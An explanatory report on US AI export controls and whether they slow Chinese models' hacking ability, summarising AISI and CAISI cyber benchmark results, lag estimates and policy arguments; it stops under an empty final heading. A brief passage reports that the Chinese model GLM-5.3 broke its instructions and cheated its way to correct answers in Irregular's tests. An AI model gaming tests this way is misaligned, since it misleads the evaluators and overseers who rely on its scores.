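# Can AI export controls change how fast a rival's AI hacking capabilities grow?

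## What do AI export controls restrict, and how could they slow a rival's hacking ability?

An export control requires a company to get government permission before it sends a technology abroad or makes it available to foreigners. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to limit China's supply of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2026 it extended the rules to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. For 18 days in June 2026 it also cut off foreign access to two AI models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Hacking is among the stated reasons. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, cites an intelligence assessment that AI models could support "powerful offensive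 cyber operations".

People disagree about whether these controls change how fast Chinese AI gets good at hacking. Some want tighter controls, including FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorses a bill on rented chips in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Others want the controls loosened, at least in part. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute attacks the June block.

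### Licences, deemed exports and letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations under powers granted by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export. BIS announces in advance how it will judge each type of application. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review", officials decide each application on its facts.

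Loosening a control often means moving from presumed denial to case-by-case review while keeping the licence requirement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this change in January 2026 for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips. An exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their own chips, and must list the remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

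BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, even if nothing crosses a border. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign. The law treats the release as an export to the person's own country, so a lab that shows a controlled design to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California needs the same licence it would need to send the design to China. BIS's *Part 734* includes the release of source code, the text that programmers write, in its definition of an export, but not the release of object code, the version that the machine runs.

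BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a licence for the exports named in the letter. The requirement takes effect at once, with no period for public comment. The law firm summary *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (Crowell & Moring, 2024) distinguishes these letters from the other warnings BIS sends companies about suspicious customers. A company may treat those other warnings as suggestions, at some risk to itself if BIS later brings a case.

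The government does not publish these letters and often sends them before it issues a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In 2022, for example, chip companies received letters before the October rule. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a trade lawyer complained that one company may get a letter while its competitor does not.

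### Chips, rented chips and models

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training means feeding data through the program and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute (processing power) can run the model. BIS therefore chose to control both the chips and the weights in its 2025 rule.

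The chip controls are the oldest and broadest. They apply based on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country needs a licence for advanced chips, just as its parent does.

BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For years, a Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent the use of chips in a foreign data centre, even if American exporters needed a licence to ship it those chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give BIS power over remote access, according to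 Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

In November BIS acted under its existing powers instead. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because the requirement applies to the hardware, BIS did not have to declare the rental itself an export. BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring the treatment of remote access into line with that of physical shipments.

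Controls on models have been much shorter-lived. The 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the weights category from its regulations, so the United States now has no standing control on model weights.

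The June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered more than the transfer of weights. It also treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export, even if the model never left the developer's servers, and lawyers doubted that it could legally do so. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that a user types a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had found that remote use of software without a transfer of code was not an export.

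Commerce might answer that a patient user can extract much of a model's ability by asking enough questions, but people can also reconstruct source code from object code with effort, and the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison seems fair. The government may have a better argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, could fit that definition. This argument would more easily support a control on particular outputs than a ban on all foreign use.

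A company's own regional ban is separate from export controls. A developer that serves its model over the internet can turn away customers in a given country under its terms of service, without a licence, and can later reverse that decision. Fable and Mythos were under no export control before June, as Just Security points out, so anything that kept Chinese users off them until then was company policy. The difference matters when judging a control's effect, because lifting the control does not readmit people whom the company already refuses to serve.

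### The skill in question

Cyber-relevant capability means an AI system's skill at finding software flaws, turning them into exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and carrying out multi-step intrusions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures it in two ways. Short tasks test single skills, such as finding vulnerabilities or working out what a compiled program does, at four levels of difficulty from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Nobody defends these networks during the test, so a high score does not show that a model could break into a well-defended one.

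Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. A defender must find a flaw before repairing it, and a working exploit is good proof that the flaw is real and urgent. An attacker needs both the flaw and the exploit to attack someone else's machine. A test of how well a model finds flaws therefore also measures its usefulness to defenders, and a control that keeps the model from foreign attackers also keeps it from foreign defenders.

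Control over such a model depends on whether its developer publishes the weights. Users can reach a closed-weight model only through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone can download it, run it and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies. Even when the weights stay private, another lab can reproduce some of a strong model's ability through distillation, which involves asking the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers.

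### Four routes to capability

A rival can turn access to compute or models into hacking ability in four ways. It can use compute to train its own models and run experiments to improve them. It can distil American models. Its hackers can use an American model in an operation instead of a Chinese one. Or it can download published weights.

| Route | What the rival gets | Control that bears on it |
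|---|---|---|
| Compute | The means to build and improve its own models | Chip licences; since November 2026, the rule on rented chips |
| Distillation | Training material from a stronger model | A control on model access, in force only in June 2026; company bans |
| Direct use | The American model's skill, while access lasts | The same as for distillation |
| Download | A copy to keep and alter | None, once the weights are public |

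The table is a simplification. Chip controls also affect distillation a little, because the lab still needs compute to train a model on the answers it collects. Direct use, unlike the other routes, doesn't change the rival's own models. It can make a hacking team more dangerous overnight, but the gain ends when the developer closes the account. A control on model access could therefore help against attacks this month without slowing Chinese AI development, or slow that development without helping against this month's attacks.

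Downloading is the route that American law controls least. The regulations exempt software already in wide circulation, and the 2025 rule on model weights never applied to open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it and that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

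A downloaded model still needs chips to run, but chip controls only weakly limit a single hacking operation because it needs so little computing power. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost about $1.19 at advertised prices with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The open-weight model most capable at hacking when AISI ran its tests, GLM-5.2, was also Chinese. A leading Chinese lab has little to gain from downloading a model weaker than its own, though a criminal group or a smaller lab might gain a lot.

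### Level, pace and lag

Arguments about export controls often confuse three quantities. A rival's level is what its best system can do today. Its pace is how fast that level rises. Its lag is the number of months between the release of a leading model and that of a rival model that performs about as well. For example, on AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months.

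Pace needs a unit. Let a frontier-month be the progress that the leading American models make in one calendar month, and let *r* be the rival's progress in frontier-months per calendar month. Each month the frontier moves ahead by 1 and the rival by *r*, so the lag changes by 1 − *r*:

lag after *t* months = lag at the start + (1 − *r*) × *t*

Suppose that a control holds the rival to *r* = 0.8 for a year. The lag grows by 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months, so a rival that began six months behind ends up 8.4 months behind. Its level still rises by 9.6 frontier-months, which puts it 3.6 frontier-months past where the best American model was at the start of the year. The lag stays constant if *r* is 1 and shrinks if *r* is above 1.

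The 1 in the formula is the American pace, and a control can lower that too. The June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that even a control on weights alone might shut out researchers whom the company needed to fix the very problem at issue. To allow for this, keep the frontier-month at its size before the rule and write *a* for the American pace, so that the lag changes by *a* − *r* each month. If a rule drags both sides down from 1 to 0.8, the change is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. A rival six frontier-months behind is still six frontier-months behind. (At the slower pace that distance takes 7.5 calendar months to cover, so the release dates of matching models would in time drift apart, but the rival would have lost no ground.)

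A control's effect is the difference between *r* with the control and *r* without it, but only one of these can be observed. Suppose the American pace stays at 1, while Chinese labs would move at 1.3 with free access to chips and 1.1 without it. With the control, the Chinese lag still shrinks by 1.2 months over a year, which looks like failure, but it is 2.4 months longer than it would have been without the control.

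## How far behind American models are Chinese ones at hacking, and do the controls explain the gap?

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind the best American ones at hacking, according to AISI. A year earlier the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was similar in the latest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), where a Chinese model from October performed about as well as an American one from June. Chinese labs have therefore kept up with rapidly improving American models and have probably gained on them. It is much harder to say whether they would have gained more without export controls, because nobody can test the models they would have built.

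### Turning scores into months

The US government tests AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

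CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method from exam research called item response theory. If two students sit different exams, their marks alone don't show who is better, because one exam may be harder. If enough other students have sat both exams, though, their marks reveal how much harder it is. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

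p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, so it can compare two models even if one has no results for some of the tasks.

On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro therefore means about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 39% of the time. CAISI converts scores to a lag in months by plotting ability against release date and finding when American models reached the Chinese model's level.

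Hacking makes up only a fifth of V4 Pro's overall ability score, so the eight-month gap mostly reflects other skills. CAISI used a single hacking benchmark, a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of them, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of the puzzles and estimated its results on the rest with the formula above.

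AISI tested the same model on hacking alone and found different lags. On short tasks, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was released.

DeepSeek's own results would put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them use questions that are not public, which are much less likely to have ended up in a model's training data.

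### GLM-5.2 and the claims of June 2026

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as equal at hacking to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and equal overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was thus four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

Press reports that June went much further and claimed that GLM-5.2 and 360 Security, a Chinese security company, had matched Mythos. At the time, the main public yardstick was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders. CAISI compared it with GLM-5.2 on two hacking benchmarks:

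| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (% of available points) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Capture the flag (% solved) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. For each one, a model gets the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for each of 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any code on the target. Because the model is given the patch, the benchmark tests how well it writes exploits but not how well it finds flaws.

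On these results, the claim about GLM-5.2 was wrong, because Mythos Preview had well over twice GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. CAISI and AISI did not include a 360 Security system in their July reports, so there is no comparable test of the other half of the claim. Even an accurate count of the flaws a company's system has found depends on how much software it searched and for how long, and doesn't show that the system could turn those flaws into working exploits.

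In the table, GPT-5.5 beats Mythos Preview at capture the flag but scores far below it on ExploitBench. Hacking evidently takes more than one skill, so a model's place on a single scale like CAISI's depends partly on which benchmarks the tester picked.

A separate AISI test supports the same match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks: 18 at the easiest level, 25 and 19 at the two middle levels, and 8 at the level of an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level. On the range called The Last Ones, over ten attempts, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. That put it level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model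 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

The Chinese models were much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so actual computing costs may differ. V4 Pro's low price would be of little use to an attacker on the range, where all its attempts failed.

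### Kimi K3 and the spring jump

On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. CAISI and AISI jointly tested it within a week, before its weights were public, but could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, so its whole score came from earlier stages. The strongest American models reached the final stage on an average of 20 flaws.

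In the same report GLM-5.2 scores 24% on ExploitBench, although CAISI had given it 21.4% two weeks earlier. Neither institute explains the difference. It might be chance. CAISI put the error on the first score at 0.9 points, and if the second score has a similar error, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 2.6 points about one time in 25. A change in the set-up seems at least as likely. CAISI allowed each model 300 messages per task in the first test, and the joint report does not state a limit. It is safer to compare Kimi K3 with the 24%, since both scores come from the same report. This makes its lead over GLM-5.2 eight points instead of eleven. The same caution applies to comparing Mythos Preview's 57.2% with the later American average of 76.2%.

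UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step attack test. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports. By July, the two best American models were succeeding in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

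The first Chinese success came only three months after the first American one, but Kimi K3's average performance was far below that of the American leaders. The difference was large despite the short lag because American models had improved so much that spring. AISI counts the improvements from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it has measured. A rival four months behind would be nearly level if the best models were improving slowly, but in mid-2026 it lacked abilities that matter a great deal in an attack.

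The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at exploits because American companies block the answers it would have needed to learn from. GLM-5.2 does not fit that pattern, because it was closer to the frontier at hacking than it was overall.

### Catching up with Mythos

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 54.4%, more than double that of GLM-5.2. On another benchmark, CyberGym, it scored 84.5%, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. These are the developer's figures, but Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the model separately and also found that its skill at writing exploits had more than doubled, according to a news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

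*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, likens GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to call an open Chinese model dangerous. It has less reason to admit that the model can do what its own restricted model could do four months earlier, so the comparison is somewhat credible. The press claim about GLM-5.2 was therefore about two months early.

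Results on whole attacks were less impressive. The AI security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed 3 of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular also caught the model breaking its instructions in separate tests. The model got some answers right by cheating, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A score that counts only correct answers can therefore overstate what a model can do.

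The strongest evidence of a Chinese model catching up came in December, when AISI compared Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Mythos 5 on three new ranges, all better protected than The Last Ones. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and some weaker login methods disabled. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

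In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never got past step 21. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, since even three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The results do support AISI's more modest conclusion that the two performed about equally well.

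Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost as much as successful ones, and three in ten attempts succeed, each success costs about $140. Failures may well cost more, because the model keeps going until its budget runs out.

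Neither model could break into the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each. AISI put no deliberate weakness in that network, and security reviewers knew of no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models succeeded in every completed run, whereas its older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, at $429 and 42.6 hours. A mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, so its times and costs may make it look better than it is.

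By December, a Chinese model had caught up with the best American models of June, but the best American models had improved again. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach the current American level in 2027.

### What the tests could be getting wrong

These networks had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. This affects estimates of how capable the models are more than estimates of the lag, because American and Chinese models had the same advantage. It would distort the lag only if one side's models were much better at avoiding detection, which AISI did not test.

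CAISI also disabled the separate filters that block dangerous requests to American models, but left in place whatever reluctance the models had learned in training. This is the right way to compare what the labs can build, but the results are a poor guide to what an attacker can get, because the public versions of the American models have their filters on. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, refused none of its tasks. An ordinary criminal with no special access could therefore find the best Chinese open model more useful than a better American one.

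Chinese models may be somewhat stronger than their scores suggest. UK AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which could have weakened the model, but then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check for problems. The estimate for Kimi K3 is the least certain, because AISI and CAISI had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

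Unreleased models are a bigger problem. Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, and says this reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If so, Moonshot could have built a model that was better at hacking than the one AISI tested. American labs hold models back too. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and Constantin notes that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Public test results therefore depend on which models each side chooses to show and when. If American labs wait longer before announcing a model, the measured lag shrinks, even if Chinese labs do nothing differently.

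AISI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The best open models are Chinese, so its figure also estimates the Chinese lag, but part of that lag may have nothing to do with China. In late 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on two hacking benchmarks. Kimi scored 50.5 and 40.0, gpt-oss scored 42.2 and 49.5, and GPT-5, OpenAI's closed model, scored 65.6 and 73.5. On average, Kimi and gpt-oss each trailed GPT-5 by about 24 points. OpenAI was under no chip controls, but a company may choose to publish a model weaker than its best.

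### How fast the gap has closed

| Chinese model | American model of similar ability | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months | CAISI, five subjects |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | AISI, short tasks |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | CAISI and AISI, hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months | AISI, The Last Ones |
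| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 4 months | Fasano and colleagues, building exploits |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 4.5 months | AISI, new ranges |

The best evidence of a trend is AISI's comparison with its own earlier work. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months, with a midpoint of 8. By mid-2026 the range was four to seven months, with a midpoint of 5.5. The lag thus fell by 2.5 months in about a year. Since the lag changes by 1 − *r* each month, where *r* is the Chinese pace relative to the American one,

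*r* = 1 + 2.5/12 ≈ 1.2

This number is rough. If the lag fell from 10 months to 4, *r* was 1.5, but if it rose from 6 months to 7, *r* was about 0.9 and Chinese labs lost ground. AISI did not publish its ranges as margins of error, but if we treat half the width of each range that way, the lag fell by 2.5 months, give or take 2.5, and *r* is between 1.0 and 1.4. Chinese labs more likely than not gained ground, but how much is very uncertain.

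It would be a mistake to estimate *r* from the ranges alone, because AISI used different networks the second time and the estimate would rest on two pairs of models. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half in October, which would give a much more dramatic *r* of about 1.6. The October lag also depends on which American model is used for comparison. If Mythos Preview, which dates from April, would have done as well as Mythos 5 on the new ranges, the lag was six months. AISI concludes only that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

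### Why the trend cannot settle the argument

China is still behind, but the lag is shrinking. Neither fact shows whether export controls have worked, because that depends on how fast Chinese labs would have moved without the controls.

The measured lag of 5.5 months could mean that the controls slowed Chinese labs, made no difference or sped them up, depending on how fast the labs would have moved without them. If they would have moved at 1.5 times the American pace, then after starting eight months behind, they would have been 8 − (0.5 × 12) = 2 months behind a year later, so the controls preserved 3.5 months of the American lead. If they would have moved at 1.2 times the American pace, the controls made no difference. At 1.1 times, they would have ended up 6.8 months behind, so the controls must have sped them up by more than a month, perhaps by forcing them to use their chips more efficiently.

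A before-and-after comparison doesn't help much either, because the chip controls were in force at both of AISI's measurements. BIS mostly loosened them in between, when it stopped enforcing one rule in May 2025 and eased another in January 2026. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that loosening, though a supporter of tight controls could cite it as the reason the lag shrank. The chips that Chinese companies owned or rented were also changing over the same period, as were the methods that labs everywhere used to train their models.

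Some catching up would also be normal without any change in policy. The leading lab has to discover what works, while a follower can read published research, study the leader's products and avoid approaches that failed. That advantage tends to shrink as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. The lag would then fall and level off, as it did after dropping from eight months to five and a half. We would see the same pattern if chip controls had started to slow Chinese labs in mid-2026.

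Controls have not kept Chinese labs below any particular level of hacking ability for long. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each matched a restricted American model within about five months. But Chinese models were still behind in December, when the best one AISI had tested failed to break into a network that OpenAI's models broke into every time.

### A comparison that would help

The most useful evidence would come from comparing Chinese labs that the same rule affects differently, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The November 2026 rule on rented chips offers a chance to do this, because some labs presumably rely heavily on data centres abroad and others hardly at all. Suppose the first group's pace falls from 1.2 to 1.0 in the year after the rule, while the second group's falls from 1.2 to 1.15. The second group's fall of 0.05 would reflect everything else that changed that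 year, so the rule's own effect would be the remaining fall of 0.15.

There is little data for this method, because there are only a few leading Chinese labs and each releases only a few major models a year. The labs also learn from one another's published weights, so a rule that slowed one would slow the others a little and make the effect look smaller than it was. The method also requires knowing how much computing power each lab rents and where, which outsiders can seldom find out.

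A second comparison would be between Chinese labs and developers that also trail the frontier but face no American chip controls, such as European companies or American developers of open models. If these developers' lag shrank as fast as the Chinese labs' lag, the cause would probably be something that all followers share. If it shrank faster, that would suggest the controls were holding Chinese labs back. Differences in money, staff and how capable a model each company chooses to release openly would make the result harder to interpret.

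Either comparison would need testers to keep using the same tasks. AISI already does this to some extent. It scored the models in its July study on 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare them with earlier models. Either comparison would also take time. If each estimate of the lag is uncertain by plus or minus a month and a half, the difference between two estimates is uncertain by about two months. A control that lowered *r* by 0.1 would add only 1.2 months to the lag in a year, so its effect would take almost two years to exceed that uncertainty.

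## Do limits on chips and rented computing power slow Chinese labs?

Chip controls probably slow Chinese labs, mainly by limiting how many experiments they can run. They do very little to stop a hacker from using a model that already exists. Nobody has measured the size of the slowdown. Published estimates cover how much computing power China would lose under stricter rules. Converting that loss into months of delay requires another assumption, which neither side of the debate usually states.

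### The case for tightening

Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It claims that AI models have improved for more than a decade mostly because developers used more compute. Labs also need compute for the experiments that lead them to better methods, so a lead in chips grows into a lead in methods. Chinese labs have talent, data and cheap energy, but China cannot make enough advanced chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total processing power of Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027.

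Chinese labs are nevertheless only months behind. Anthropic says this is because they smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models. It argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed those channels. It also says that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first use of a system that finds software flaws and chains them together without human help.

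A former US National Security Council official goes further in the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming* (2026), writing that Chinese models would trail by "years, not months" without American and allied technology. The official estimates the current American lead at about seven months and says it could grow to 18 or more, with each extra month giving another bank, hospital or power grid time to repair its systems. To widen the lead that much, Washington would have to stop all sales of AI chips to China, require licences for large chip orders anywhere in the world, and cut off China's access to rented chips, American models and advanced chipmaking machines.

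Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls, because it competes with cheaper Chinese models and needs the same chips that Chinese labs want to buy. Its better evidence comes from Chinese executives, who say that a shortage of compute holds them back and blame the export controls. An executive at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". These executives want more chips, which gives them a reason to say this, though they have no reason to make American policy look effective.

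We can't test this argument by measuring how far behind Chinese labs are, because any result would fit it. A large lag would be taken as evidence that the controls worked, and a small one as evidence that the labs evaded them. The argument becomes testable only when the government closes one of the channels and we can watch whether the lag grows.

The "years, not months" claim is even harder to test, because it describes a China with no American or allied technology, which no new rule can bring about. Chinese labs already own many American chips. According to the same article, China bought more deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, from the Dutch company ASML in 2024 than all other countries combined.

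### Chip rules since 2022

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS changed the limits in October 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, it also required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips just below the new limits, exempted chips for consumer products, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies in other countries. In 2024 BIS added the fast memory that AI chips depend on to the controls.

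Tighter controls also cost American sellers money. When the US government required export licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

Policy then loosened. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce its new worldwide licensing scheme, and in January 2026 it made H200 sales possible under fairly strict conditions. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer to screen its own customers so that barred companies cannot use the chips remotely. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, only exporters who meet all the conditions qualify for case-by-case review, while everyone else still faces a presumption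 of denial.

Nvidia's H200 is a version of its 2022 chip, the H100, with more memory. It is an older chip, but it would still be an upgrade for many Chinese buyers. David Feith writes for the Hudson Institute that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, remains behind the H100. He estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. But H200 sales have been limited, partly because Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

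### The rule on rented chips

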